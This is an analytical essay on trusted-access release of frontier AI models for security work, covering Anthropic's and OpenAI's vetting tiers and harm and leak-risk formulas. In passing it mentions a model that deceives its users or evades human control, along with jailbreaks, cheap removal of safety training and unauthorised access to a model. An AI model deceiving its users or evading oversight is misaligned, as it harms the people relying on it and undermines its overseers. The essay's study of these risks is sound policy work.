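# Is an AI Model That Is Safe for Trusted Partners Safe for Everyone?

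## What it means to release an AI model only to trusted users

On 7 April 2026 the AI company Anthropic introduced a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, but withheld it from the public. It gave access to eleven launch partners, including Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft and the bank JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. Anthropic restricted access because of what the model could do to such software. It reported in *Project Glasswing* (2026) that in the preceding weeks the model had found thousands of serious vulnerabilities (flaws that let an attacker crash a system or break into it), including some in every major operating system and web browser. One of them, in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its tight security, had gone unnoticed for 27 years.

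An attacker who has found a flaw still has to write an exploit, the code that makes use of it. In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*, the software developer Simon Willison (2026) cited Anthropic's own tests on flaws in the Firefox browser. The company's next-best model had produced working exploits twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview produced them 181 times. Willison thought the restriction was a reasonable trade-off because it gave trusted teams time to get ahead. Nolan (2026) recalled in *Anthropic is giving companies, including Amazon, Apple, and Microsoft, access* that a Chinese state-sponsored group had already used AI agents, through Anthropic's earlier tools, to get into roughly 30 targets.

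Under trusted access, a developer releases a model, or a less restricted version of it, only to users it has vetted. General release means release to anyone who accepts the ordinary terms of use. Anthropic and its competitor OpenAI now do both, so their users fall into access tiers, classes of users who share the same permissions and safeguards. Trusted access has continued after the emergency that prompted it. Anthropic still offers its November 2026 model only to security teams and life scientists who have passed its verification programmes, according to the model's product page, *Claude Mythos 5.2*. The question here is whether safe use by people like these shows much about how safely the public would use the same model.

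### Weights, safeguards and configurations

A trained model is a very large set of numbers, called weights. A developer can publish the weights, which lets anyone with suitable hardware run a copy, or keep them on servers it controls and let people send requests over the internet. Anthropic gave its partners the second kind of access to Mythos Preview. They use the model through Anthropic's own interface or the cloud services of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, and do not receive a copy of it.

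A developer that hosts its model can still correct mistakes after release. Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, note that a host can monitor how people use the model, slow or cut off their access, update the protections, and withdraw the model. The developer can do none of this with a downloaded copy, and users can remove the copy's protections cheaply. Toh and Jain cite an experiment in which researchers undid the safety training of Llama 2-Chat 70B, whose weights Meta had published, for under $200 of computing. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes the spread of risk from published weights as irreversible.

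Safeguards are measures that stop a model from helping with harm. Developers train models to refuse certain requests and monitor accounts for suspicious patterns. They also run safety classifiers, separate AI systems that check requests or answers and block or redirect those they classify as dangerous. Sometimes a less capable model answers a flagged request instead, which is called a fallback. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to act as if a safeguard were absent, and a universal jailbreak works across most requests. Anthropic acknowledged in June 2026 that completely preventing universal jailbreaks is probably impossible. It aimed instead to make them slow and costly enough to catch before anyone uses them at scale.

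A developer can run the same model weights with many safeguards or few, and with or without tools such as a web browser. So the developer's safety judgment applies to a configuration, which is the model together with its safeguards, tools and permissions.

Safeguards are hard to set for security work because harmful requests often do not look harmful. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) gives the example of a request to find vulnerabilities in "my code". A programmer might send it to repair the code, and an attacker might send the same words to break into a system. Abilities that can be used for both protection and harm are called dual-use. A safeguard based only on the wording has to allow both requests or block both. Vetting users is attractive because knowing something about who is asking makes it possible to treat the two differently.

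Vetting users does more to prevent misuse than misalignment. Misuse is harm that a user intends and the model helps to cause. Misalignment is harmful behaviour by the model that neither its developer nor its user wanted, such as deceiving the person it is working for. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) similarly distinguishes malicious use from malfunctions, and includes loss of control over AI systems among the malfunctions. A background check on a bank's security team makes misuse less likely. It doesn't change how the model behaves, though a skilled team may notice problems sooner.

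### Partner organisations, verified individuals, outside researchers

Anthropic's April programme, Project Glasswing, began with a list of organisations that Anthropic had picked. The list grew by about 150 in June, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). In this form of trusted access, the developer licenses a model to an organisation, which in practice decides which of its employees can use it.

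OpenAI put more weight on the individual. It opened its Trusted Access for Cyber programme in February 2026, and in April extended it to thousands of individual defenders and hundreds of teams. Applicants go through a know-your-customer (KYC) check. As in banking, the firm verifies who a customer is, and sometimes what they do, before providing a service. Individuals must provide a government identity document, according to Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access*, and since September members have also needed a login key tied to a physical device. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) described the programme as a shift from restricting what models can do towards verifying who gets to use the most sensitive abilities. OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) justified this approach on the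 principle that it is neither practical nor appropriate to decide centrally who gets to defend themselves.

OpenAI's and Anthropic's approaches differ but overlap. OpenAI first released GPT-5.4-Cyber, which it had trained to refuse security work less often, to vetted security vendors, organisations and researchers. By October 2026, security teams could apply to an Anthropic programme with three access tiers.

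Researcher access lets outside testers and academics study what a model can do, how its safeguards break, and whether it misbehaves. Before the June release, for instance, Anthropic had the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, try to defeat the classifiers on its public model. Toh and Jain treat access for auditors and testers as a class that spans the tiers, because systems well short of the frontier need such scrutiny too. A biologist who uses Mythos 5.2 to design proteins is a trusted customer rather than a researcher in this sense, because the biologist isn't studying the model itself.

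### From staged release to a head start for defenders

These arrangements date back to February 2019, when OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that could continue a text in passable English, but declined to publish the full version. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) explained that the company feared the model could be used to produce fake news, impersonation and spam in bulk. OpenAI first released a small version with 124 million parameters (roughly, weights), then larger ones in May and August, and after nine months the full version with 1.5 billion. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) explains that the delay was meant to give OpenAI time to study the risks at each size and everyone else time to adapt. Meanwhile, four academic partners studied the model under a non-commercial legal agreement or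 through a secure interface. One of them, a centre on terrorism at the Middlebury Institute, looked at how extremists might use it. This was an early form of researcher access, and OpenAI hoped the whole process would serve as a test case for later developers.

Staged release only delays public access, however. At each stage, OpenAI put weights on the open internet and could not take them back. Toby Shevlane's *Structured access* (2022) proposed a more lasting kind of control. It pointed out that a model is a tool as well as information, so its owner can let people use it without handing it over. Debate about publication had treated models as information to disclose or keep secret. Under structured access, the developer deals with users at arm's length and restricts what they may do with the system. It must also prevent them from getting round the restrictions by modifying or reverse-engineering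 the system. The aim is to keep dangerous abilities out of wide circulation while still allowing safe uses. GPT-2's release was not structured access, because anyone who downloaded the model had the tool itself.

Hosted access lets a developer set different limits for different users, and so offer tiers of access. One problem is that the developer controls the model but not its output, so a user who has obtained a working exploit can pass it on as easily as any other text. Another is that the developer decides who may do what. Critics raised that complaint again in 2026, when Fortune (2026) reported that some security experts and open-source programmers believed the world would be safer if every defender, not only Anthropic's chosen partners, could use Mythos to find and repair flaws.

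Hosting a model does not guarantee that its weights stay private either. In *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023), Irene Solaiman, who had led the GPT-2 report, notes that Stability AI first offered its image generator Stable Diffusion as a hosted service, and the weights leaked 12 days later.

Staged release and structured access both withhold something from people who might abuse it. In 2025, policy researchers made a different case for tiered access, which they called differential access: giving defenders better tools than attackers have. They assumed that attackers will eventually get capable models, whether by using open-weight models a little behind the frontier, by theft, or by building their own. If a developer denies dangerous security capabilities to everyone, they argued, defenders will be unequipped when attackers catch up, a situation called "offensive overhang". They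 therefore favored equipping some defenders early.

How many users should get access depends on how capable the model is. With a weak model, the developer should push for the widest possible use. With a stronger one, it should grade access by identity and need, so that a vetted security researcher might get help proving that a flaw is exploitable but not planning a campaign against a named target. A model that would give a criminal gang the reach of a well-funded intelligence service should still go to some defenders, but very few, chosen by whether they can use it securely and how many others depend on them. These criteria favour makers of operating systems, because one repair protects everyone who relies on their software. Schools, hospitals and water utilities are less likely to qualify, although they are constantly attacked and can afford little protection. The few organisations that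 do get access also become worthwhile targets for anyone who wants the model.

Anthropic justified Project Glasswing by arguing that abilities like those of Mythos Preview would soon spread to less careful actors, and that defenders had to act first.

### One question, put two ways

By that reasoning, a model can be safe enough for a few dozen software companies but too dangerous for the public. There are two objections to this conclusion, from opposite sides.

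The argument for general release is that partners used the model without harm, so everyone can. Developers seldom say this so directly, but Solaiman and colleagues hint at it in the GPT-2 report, where they list "minimal evidence of misuse so far" among several reasons for publishing the larger versions. Anthropic's public release in 2026 could be read the same way. The company went from a model that only a handful of organisations could use to a public one of the same class in under three months, as Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) noted. But Anthropic based that decision on its safeguards, which it said had become robust enough, rather than on its partners' good behaviour. The public version also had more safeguards than the partners' version.

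The objection to tiering is that a model too dangerous for everyone is also too dangerous for partners, because what partners have will not stay with them. Leakage occurs when access, weights or dangerous outputs pass from a trusted user to someone nobody vetted. It may take only one insider who abuses legitimate access. Outputs can even transfer a model's abilities through distillation, in which a developer copies a model by training another on its answers. The objection gained force two weeks after the Mythos announcement, when Bloomberg reported that an unauthorised online group had been using the model since launch day. Tech Brew (2026) wrote that this raised questions about the effectiveness of a limited rollout. David Lindner, the security chief of the software firm Contrast Security, was unsurprised, telling Fortune (2026) that thousands of people across the partner companies probably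 had access, which made a leak nearly inevitable.

Logically, the two arguments rest on one claim. Let P stand for "the model is safe in partners' hands" and E for "the model is safe in everyone's hands". The argument for release needs "if P, then E". The objection needs "if not E, then not P". Each is the contrapositive of the other, and a statement and its contrapositive are true or false together. A critic who presses the objection as a general rule has therefore granted the developer a route to general release: establish that partners are safe, and the public follows. The developer is in a similar bind. By giving a model to partners and withholding it from everyone else, it asserts P and denies E, which amounts to denying that P implies E. It cannot then offer the partners' record, on its own, as proof that the public is ready. Something else has to have changed, as Anthropic said its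 safeguards had. (A clean record is in any case evidence for P, and not the same thing as P.)

People who make either argument also usually overlook that partners and the public may get different configurations of a model. In June 2026 Anthropic gave its partners Claude Mythos 5 and the public Claude Fable 5, which were the same underlying model with different safeguards, so the public did not get quite the same system that partners had used safely. OpenAI made a related point about its own programme, that risk depends on the user and the level of access as well as on the model. Since no group of users is free of risk, "safe" in these arguments has to mean that the expected harm is low enough to accept. The dispute is then about how much harm to expect from the people a developer has vetted, how much to expect from everybody else, and how much of the harm from unvetted people would come through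 access given to vetted ones.

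## How to compare the risk from trusted users with the risk from the public

Over a year, an access tier can produce harm in three ways. Some users set out to cause it, some access reaches people nobody vetted, and some harm happens without anyone intending it. A simple model adds these up:

expected harm = N·m·s·H + ℓ·L + N·a·A

The first term covers misuse. N is the number of users in the tier, m is the share who intend harm, s is the chance that such a user gets effective help from the model, and H is the harm that results when one does. Vetting lowers m, by an amount that depends on how many malicious applicants pass the checks. Safeguards lower s. H depends on both the model's capabilities and the user's access, so a corrupt engineer at an operating system company could do more damage with an exploit than a stranger could.

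In the second term, ℓ is the chance of a leak during the year and L is the harm if one happens. In the third, a is the number of harmful accidents per user and A is the average harm per accident. Accidents include users' mistakes and misaligned behaviour by the model, and vetting does little to prevent either. Records from biological laboratories give a sense of how often vetted people have accidents. *Containing the accidental laboratory escape of potential pandemic influenza viruses* reports that, according to data from 2010, 10,639 US workers had official approval to handle dangerous pathogens and toxins. Between 2004 and 2010, the US authorities received 639 reports of releases, or about 90 a year. Eleven of them involved infected workers, none of whom died or infected anyone else.

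### A million public users and ten thousand partners

Suppose, for illustration, that a developer has 1,000,000 public users, of whom 1 in 10,000 intends harm, and 10,000 users at partner organisations, of whom 1 in 100,000 does. The public then includes 100 malicious users. The partners include 0.1 on average, so about one in ten partner programmes of this size would have a malicious user.

If neither group faces any safeguards and every malicious user succeeds, the developer should expect 100 successes among the public and 0.1 among the partners. This thousandfold gap arises mostly because the partner group is 100 times smaller. Vetting makes its members only 10 times less likely to be malicious, so a partner programme with a million users would have 10 malicious ones.

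Now suppose the developer adds safeguards to the public version and leaves the partners' version without any:

| Share of public attempts stopped | Expected public successes | Expected partner successes |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100 | 0.1 |
| 90% | 10 | 0.1 |
| 99% | 1 | 0.1 |
| 99.9% | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 99.99% | 0.01 | 0.1 |

The two risks are equal when N·m·s is the same for both groups. For the public, this requires an s of 0.1 ÷ 100, or 0.001, which means the safeguards must stop 99.9% of attempts. If they stop more than that, the public version carries less misuse risk than the partners' version, even though it runs on the same weights and a thousand times as many malicious people can use it. Whether the model is safer with partners therefore depends on how each version is configured.

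The break-even point also depends on H. If a malicious insider at a partner would do ten times as much damage as a malicious member of the public, 99% is enough to make the two risks equal.

The example assumes that each malicious user makes one attempt, but real attackers try again. If each attempt has an independent 1% chance of success, someone who makes 100 attempts has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once, and the expected number of malicious members of the public who succeed rises from 1 to 63. A developer's advertised 99% block rate is therefore not enough to determine s.

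In *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025) propose a way to estimate it. A red team, people paid to get round the safeguards, works through a set of harmful requests while the developer records how many each member gets answered and how long it takes. Whenever the developer would have banned a member's account, it adds time to that member's score instead. A separate team works out how much time to add by trying to get past the identity checks on new accounts. The developer then combines the results with estimates of how long would-be attackers would keep trying, and subtracts the harm they would have caused without the model. This yields a better s than a block rate does, but only for novices, whom Clymer and colleagues define as people with little relevant experience and less than $30,000. A corrupt security engineer at a partner is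 not a novice, so the same estimate can't simply be used for both tiers.

### A published estimate, and what drives it

Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) make the closest published comparison in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*. They divide cybercrime into ten kinds and, for each, multiply the number of attacks by the chance of success and the harm per success. They then scale the extra harm from AI according to how the developer releases the model. Each scaling factor combines attackers' access, how much of the model's ability they retain, how fast they can use it and their chance of avoiding detection, plus an allowance for leakage.

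If ordinary public access counts as 1, trusted access counts as 0.001 for low-skilled criminals but 0.09 for states, whose agents can pose as legitimate customers. With these weights, a model as capable as Mythos Preview would cause $67.9 billion a year in additional harm under public access, $39.3 billion if the public version has safety filters, and $0.32 billion under trusted access, or about 1/200 of the harm under public access without filters.

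That result depends heavily on who is assumed to cause the harm. About 73% of the public figure comes from phishing, business email fraud and common malware, the work of the less skilled criminals whom vetting is best at excluding. Vetting is least effective against the two most skilled classes of attacker, but they contribute only about $0.25 billion, because Anterola and colleagues assume that the model adds little to what a state can already do. If states caused all of the harm, trusted access would cut it about 11-fold. Anterola and colleagues call the scaling factors "uncited author priors" and offer them as targets for an audit. The calculation also leaves out any benefit to defenders, so the public figure is probably too high.

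The safety filters in this model remove only 40% to 55% of public exposure. With the same dollar figures, filters that removed 99% would reduce the public total to about $0.68 billion, and the two forms of release would break even at about 99.5%. That is close to the 99.9% in the simpler example, but the similarity is partly luck because neither calculation uses measured inputs. In both cases, a developer would need evidence that its filters reach the break-even point.

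Security analysts have long argued about multiplying such terms. The US National Academies' *Review of the Department of Homeland Security's Approach to Risk Analysis* (2010) accepted threat, vulnerability and consequence as a suitable way to break down the risk of terrorism. *Some Limitations of “Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence”* (Cox, 2008) warned that methods based on multiplying the three can misdirect spending on protection. One reason for caution is that the terms may be correlated. Suppose that 99 of 100 malicious public users are amateurs who each have a 1% chance of success and would do one unit of harm, while the other is an expert who has a 50% chance and would do 1,000 units. Multiplying the averages gives an expected harm of about 16 units, whereas adding up each person's expected harm gives about 501.

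The remedy is to calculate the first term separately for each kind of attacker, as Anterola and colleagues do. This matters especially for partners, because a malicious person who passes the vetting is likely to be more skilled than average. Stronger public safeguards may also raise ℓ, because they make a partner's login more valuable to steal.

### The chance that at least one partner leaks

Suppose each partner has a chance p of leaking access in a given year, independently of the others. The chance that one partner doesn't leak is 1 − p, and the chance that none of n partners does is (1 − p) multiplied by itself n times. The chance of at least one leak is therefore

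ℓ = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If p is 1%, ℓ is about 39% for 50 partners and 87% for 200. Project Glasswing had roughly 50 partners at its launch in April and 200 after its expansion in June. To keep ℓ below 5% with 200 partners, each partner's yearly risk would have to be below about 1 in 3,900.

Grimes (2016), in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, used the same expression to model how long a group can keep a secret. He assumed each member had a small yearly chance of exposing it, on purpose or by accident, and estimated that chance from three secrets that had come out. These were PRISM, the US National Security Agency's internet surveillance programme, which lasted six years and involved at most 30,000 people; the Tuskegee study, in which US health officials withheld treatment from Black men with syphilis (25 years, at most 6,700 people); and the FBI's use of unsound forensic methods (six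 years, about 500 people). His estimates were about 4 in a million per person per year for PRISM and Tuskegee, and 245 in a million for the FBI, assuming that each secret had at least an even chance of coming out by the time it did. Even at the lowest rate, a secret shared by about 2,500 people has a 5% chance of getting out within five years.

The risk from trusted access depends heavily on which of those estimates is right. For 10,000 partner employees, the leak formula gives a 4% chance of a leak each year at the lowest rate and a 91% chance at the highest.

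Grimes's paper drew criticism within days. In *Basic mathematical flaw in the methods section* (2016), a reader posting as nmrqip pointed out that when the group shrank over time, the calculated chance that the secret had already come out could fall, though the real chance cannot. Grimes's *Correction* (2016) fixed the error, which did not affect groups of constant size. Another reader objected that three cases, one of them more than 50 times the others, could not support a general value of p.

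Hagen (2022), in *Do Conspiracies Tend to Fail?*, makes a more basic objection. Grimes could study only secrets that had come out, and nobody knows how many haven't, so his p may be too high. Grimes conceded this was possible. To give the conspirators the benefit of the doubt, he also counted an institution's whole staff instead of only the people who knew the secret, which lowers p. Hagen adds that the three cases have little in common, and cites the philosopher M Dentith's observation that the people who exposed them were not conspirators.

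Those whistleblowers wanted to stop something they thought was wrong, whereas someone who lends a colleague's login to a friend, or sells it, has different motives. Grimes also left out exposure by outsiders, but a hacker can steal a partner's access. His formula is therefore useful for trusted access, but not with his values of p.

Experts can disagree about p even when they use the same data. *Gain-of-Function Research*, an ethical analysis of experiments that make pathogens more dangerous, reports two estimates of the risk that a laboratory accident starts a pandemic. The epidemiologists Marc Lipsitch and Thomas Inglesby estimated it at 0.01% to 0.1% per laboratory per year. The virologist Ron Fouchier used the same data, allowed for the special precautions in his own laboratory, and calculated that such an accident would start a pandemic once every 33 billion years.

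### Correlated, small and short leaks

The leak formula assumes that partners leak independently, but they may share a contractor, a login service or a cloud provider. In the extreme case, all 200 depend on one contractor with a 1% yearly chance of a breach, and otherwise never leak. The chance of any leak in a year is then 1% instead of 87%, but a breach exposes every partner at once. The expected number of leaking partners is two a year either way. If a single leak does all the damage, as theft of the weights could, correlated leaks are better for the developer because years with a leak are rarer. They are worse if the developer could not handle 200 breaches at once.

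Many leaks are smaller than that. A stolen login gives a few people access to a hosted model, and the developer can cut them off once it notices. Each such leak does its own damage, so the expected damage is the damage per leak times the expected number of leaks, n·p, rather than times the chance of at least one. With 50 partners and a p of 1%, n·p is half a leak a year.

In the worked example, the risk from a leak depends heavily on how quickly the developer revokes access. Suppose a bad leak puts the unprotected partner version within reach of all 100 malicious members of the public, and their successes would be spread evenly over a year. If the developer never cuts them off, leakage adds 50 expected successes a year to the partners' 0.1. The public version with 99% protection produces one. If the developer revokes access after two weeks, leakage adds about 1.9, and after two days about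 0.3. The two versions carry equal risk if the developer revokes access in a little under a week. With these numbers, a developer choosing between more background checks and faster detection of stolen logins should probably choose faster detection, because misuse by the partners themselves accounts for so little of the total.

However, revoking access doesn't help once someone has copied an exploit or stolen the weights. In those cases, L hardly depends on how fast the developer reacts, so the developer can only reduce p or the number of partners.

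### Is safety a property of the model?

Most of the formula's terms describe users, safeguards and circumstances. *AI safety is not a model property* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2024) argues that safety in general depends on more than the model. It points out that a phishing email is an ordinary email that links to a malicious web page, which the model writing the email never sees. A model can therefore refuse to write all phishing emails only by refusing to write any emails. Likewise, most questions that a bioterrorist would ask concern synthetic biology in general, and a propagandist can ask for accurate news summaries and add the misleading context afterwards. A model lacks the information to tell harmful requests from harmless ones, so testing the model alone cannot show whether it is safe.

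Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that the main defences should be outside the model, such as in email scanners. They also favour monitoring, because an analyst reviewing hundreds of requests from one account has much more information than a model answering one of them.

Narayanan and Kapoor's argument holds well for dual-use security work, and it is the best reason for having access tiers. Vetting supplies only some of the missing context, though, because the developer learns who is asking but not what that person will do with the answer. In 2024 they also judged that openly available models added little risk in cybersecurity, at least for the automated discovery of vulnerabilities, but that is hard to maintain for a model like Mythos Preview.

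The essay allows for exceptions. Sexual images of children are harmful whatever anyone does with them, so a model should refuse to make them for any user. Narayanan and Kapoor also limit their claim mainly to misuse and say it applies less strongly to other failures, such as accidents.

A lack of ability is another exception. If a model can't help with an attack, s is zero for partners and public alike, and nobody needs to know who the users are. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) uses the term "inability safety case" for a structured argument that a system is safe because it lacks the relevant capability. Evidence of inability carries over from one group of users to another, but it may not hold for users who can run the model with more computation than the testers did. Anterola and colleagues cite tests on a simulated 32-step attack on a company network,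 in which Claude Opus 4.6 never finished in 10 attempts and Mythos Preview finished 6 times out of 10. Success in these tests kept rising with the amount of computation a model could use, and the testers found no plateau.

Misalignment fits the essay's thesis least well. *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (McDermid, Jia and Habli, 2025) contrasts the traditional engineering approach, which assesses a system where people will use it, with work on traits that a model may carry into any setting, such as an ability to evade human control. The amount of damage from a deceptive model depends on its permissions, and so on its configuration. But the tendency to deceive is in the weights, so the developer can study it before deciding who the users will be.

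Cullen (2024) replies to Narayanan and Kapoor in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*, defending the model's role on different grounds by arguing that it sometimes makes sense to intervene on the model and sometimes on the system or its setting. That is true, but it concerns where to put safeguards. A developer might sensibly train a model to refuse certain requests even if their danger depends entirely on who sends them.

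The difference between these dangers determines what we can learn from trusted partners' experience. Their good behaviour shows little about m for the public. But if they caught Mythos 5 deceiving its users, that would be a warning that Fable 5 might do the same, because the two are the same underlying model. The inference is weaker when the developer has altered the weights. Toh and Jain argue that a safety test of one model does not carry over to further-trained versions of it. OpenAI trained GPT-5.4-Cyber further to make it refuse less, so what its vetted users learn about its behaviour may not hold for the model OpenAI offers everyone else.

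## How AI companies decide which organisations to trust

Anthropic invited the first partners to join Project Glasswing. In June 2026, when the programme grew from roughly 50 partners to about 200, Anthropic said that a successful attack on any partner's code could be catastrophic. It estimated that a major attack on most partners could affect more than 100 million people. The new members came from more than 15 countries and from industries with few partners in the first group, such as power, water, healthcare, communications and hardware. Many were companies or non-profits that maintain code that other organisations and governments rely on. Each new member had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before it got access.

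Anthropic mostly measured the benefit of giving these organisations access. The number of people who depend on a company's software doesn't obviously affect whether one of its engineers is dishonest, but a dishonest engineer can do more harm when that number is large. Large software companies probably have better security departments than most applicants, but that is a side effect of choosing them for their importance. Only the security requirements directly addressed the risk of a leak.

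Anthropic also could not reach enough defenders by invitation. It expected that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and software maintainers would need the most advanced security tools, about a thousand times as many as it had admitted to Glasswing. It planned to keep adding infrastructure providers, open-source maintainers and safety testers, and to serve many others through a programme they could apply to.

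### Applying to the Cyber Verification Program

Anthropic had opened that programme, the Cyber Verification Program, in April for its less capable Opus and Sonnet models. It had a single, fairly permissive level of access. In September the firm Fintable posted the approval e-mail it had received, *You have been approved into the Cyber Verification Program!* (2026). In it, Anthropic told the firm that it would no longer block dual-use security work on the firm's account by default. Its examples were basic penetration testing (trying to break into a system with its owner's permission), red teaming (imitating a real attacker, often over a longer period) and bug bounty work (looking for flaws that a company pays outsiders to report).

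In October Anthropic divided the programme into three tiers and added the Mythos models. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) sets out the rules:

| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permitted work | Security operations, incident response, malware analysis, confirming suspected flaws | Authorised penetration testing and red teaming, writing exploits and attack tools | Authorised attacks on critical infrastructure to test it, research into the most severe techniques |
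| Who can apply | Organisations and individuals | Organisations only | Organisations only |
| Approved users | No default limit | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |
| Target time for a decision | Two days | Two weeks | None set |

Every tier includes Mythos 5.2, so moving up a tier changes what the safeguards allow but not the model. The kind of red teaming Fintable was approved for now requires the second tier on the newer models. Members who joined before October keep their old terms on the models they were already using, according to an earlier October version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026).

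Anthropic reserves Specialized Access, its top tier, for teams that have to attack systems such as power grids, flight operating systems or interbank transfers in order to test them. Running a power grid does not qualify an organisation, and Anthropic directs most infrastructure operators to Defense Access. Applicants for Specialized Access must show that they have authority to attack the systems they test and list the work that Red Team Access does not allow. Anthropic reviews each application in depth with the US government.

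Anthropic is making an exception for Glasswing's members by moving them into Specialized Access without a new review for current models. Newcomers must prove that they need to do high-risk offensive testing to get this access, but a company that Anthropic invited to Glasswing because millions of people use its software does not.

### The evidence an applicant needs

Suppose a retailer wants Red Team Access for its own testers. An administrator of the retailer's account submits one application for the whole organisation, giving its legal name, address and registration number, and proves their own identity. The retailer must also document its security programme. It can do this with the cybersecurity disclosures in its most recent annual report, a valid ISO/IEC 27001 certificate, a SOC 2 Type II report, or a paid bug bounty at least a year old. The certificate and the SOC 2 report are both outside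 assessments of how an organisation protects information.

The organisation also names the testing team and its leader, gives the approximate headcount, and confirms that someone with authority over each system approves every test in advance. It has to show that the team can do the work, with professional certificates, published research or a redacted report from an internal test.

A penetration-testing firm needs much less to apply. It needs one credential in its own name, such as a recognised testing accreditation or full membership of FIRST, an international association of incident-response teams. A recent credit for finding a flaw listed in CVE, the public catalogue of known vulnerabilities, also counts. A smaller firm with none of these must have been registered for at least a year, publish information about its services, employ at least two certified testers, and supply a redacted contract,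 test report or client reference from the past 12 months. Anthropic doesn't guarantee approval to a firm that meets these requirements.

Much of this evidence shows skill better than it shows honesty. A certificate in offensive security proves that a tester can break into systems, but a criminal could earn one too. A CVE credit is somewhat more reassuring because it usually means that the finder reported the flaw, though a patient attacker could report one to gain trust. The one-year rule and the client document probably do more to keep out impostors, because they make a fake firm slow and difficult to set up.

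Honest, skilled applicants can still be turned down. Under the earlier October rules, Anthropic considered an organisation's legal environment and the risk that someone would divert the model's capabilities or could force the organisation to share access. It was also more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or law enforcement customers. In the formula for expected harm, these considerations affect ℓ, the chance of a leak, more than m, the share of users who intend harm. For example, a government might have the power to order a firm with no dishonest employees to hand over its login.

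### Security promises and seats

Applicants must also declare that they have certain security controls. For Defense Access, Anthropic requires them to use multi-factor authentication (a second proof of identity at login) and to replace their API keys at least every seven days. An API key is a string of characters that a program uses to log in, so anyone who copies it can use the account. From 15 December 2026, Defense Access will also require a phishing-resistant login method and will no longer allow long-lived keys.

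Red Team applicants need phishing-resistant logins. They must also attest to having company accounts, devices under the organisation's control, restrictions on outgoing network traffic, and background checks. Specialized Access adds a single central login and managed devices with malware protection.

If an organisation qualifies for a lower tier, Anthropic gives it access to that tier while reviewing the rest of its application. Organisations it refuses can reapply after seven days. This helps honest applicants who sent the wrong document, but it could also help dishonest ones. A dishonest applicant with a 10% chance of passing each review would have a 65% chance of getting in within ten attempts, if the reviews were independent. Reviewers who can see the earlier applications should be able to prevent most of this increase.

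After approval, the organisation's administrator usually decides who gets access. The administrator can add people later without a new application, but in the two upper tiers the new people must belong to the team named in the application. In Anthropic's developer console, every administrator counts towards the limit of 75 or 25 people, and an organisation that exceeds its limit loses access in all its workspaces until it is back within it. On the Team plan, however, every user in the organisation gets Defense Access, whatever their job.

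These limits matter because each extra user makes a leak of access more likely. If every user had a 1 in 10,000 chance of leaking access in a year, independently of the others, a red team of 75 would have a 0.7% chance of at least one leak, and an organisation with 10,000 Defense users would have a 63% chance. The lowest tier allows less dangerous work, but most of the leaks could easily happen there.

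In every tier, Anthropic prohibits mass destruction of data or devices, denial-of-service attacks (flooding a system until it stops working), damage to the physical world, extortion and election interference. It also prohibits any request with "stated malicious intent", a rule that will mostly catch careless attackers. Approval for security work does not extend to other fields, so a red team allowed to write exploits still faces the ordinary restrictions on biology.

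### The customers of an approved organisation

By default, approval covers work on an organisation's own code, products and infrastructure, along with independent bug bounty research. To use the model for customers, the organisation needs further approval for each service or product. This seriously restricts penetration-testing firms, whose business is testing other people's systems. A firm could pass the review for Red Team Access and still have to wait for that further approval before using the model on a client's network.

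The restriction exists because Anthropic has not vetted the approved firms' customers. Suppose 200 firms each build the model into a product with 5,000 customers. The programme then serves a million people, as many as the public in the previous section's example. If those customers can send the model any instructions they like, vetting the firms achieves very little, because about as many customers will be malicious as among that public, and they will be using the version with fewer safeguards.

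Anthropic restricts what customers can do and see. Its *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (August 2026) argued that direct access carries the greatest risk, because a malicious user can try to steer the model towards harm. Someone who receives only a patch (a repair for a flaw) or a security alert has much less opportunity to do so.

The October rules apply this idea to approved organisations. In what Anthropic calls a managed service, the organisation's staff operate the model and review the finished work before the customer gets it. In a constrained product, customers use a tool built on the model but can't direct the model or see its raw output. Anthropic at first only collected expressions of interest in constrained products, but now takes applications for defensive ones that retain data for monitoring. It does not yet accept products that let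 customers write their own prompts. A named company officer has to sign off on each service or product, and an organisation that serves customers without approval can lose its place in the programme.

Anthropic's own scanner, Claude Security, works in a similar way. Since August, companies on Anthropic's Enterprise plan have been able to use it to scan their code with Mythos. They receive a list of flaws with severity ratings and suggested repairs, and a person must approve each repair. These companies do not need to join the verification programme because they never interact with the model directly.

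A finished report can still be dangerous, because a list of unrepaired flaws helps anyone who wants to attack the software. The risk therefore depends heavily on whether the customer owns the code. Even when it does, commercial programs often contain open-source components that many other companies use, so a customer that scans its own product may also learn about flaws in theirs.

### OpenAI's Daybreak Blue and Red

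OpenAI now offers trusted access for security work in two tiers under the name Daybreak. OpenAI recommends that most security teams start with Daybreak Blue, which is for analysing malware, reviewing code, responding to incidents and checking fixes. Individual adults, companies and governments can apply for it. Daybreak Red is for advanced security assessments and controlled research into vulnerabilities. Only organisations can apply for it, although a few individuals have access as exceptions.

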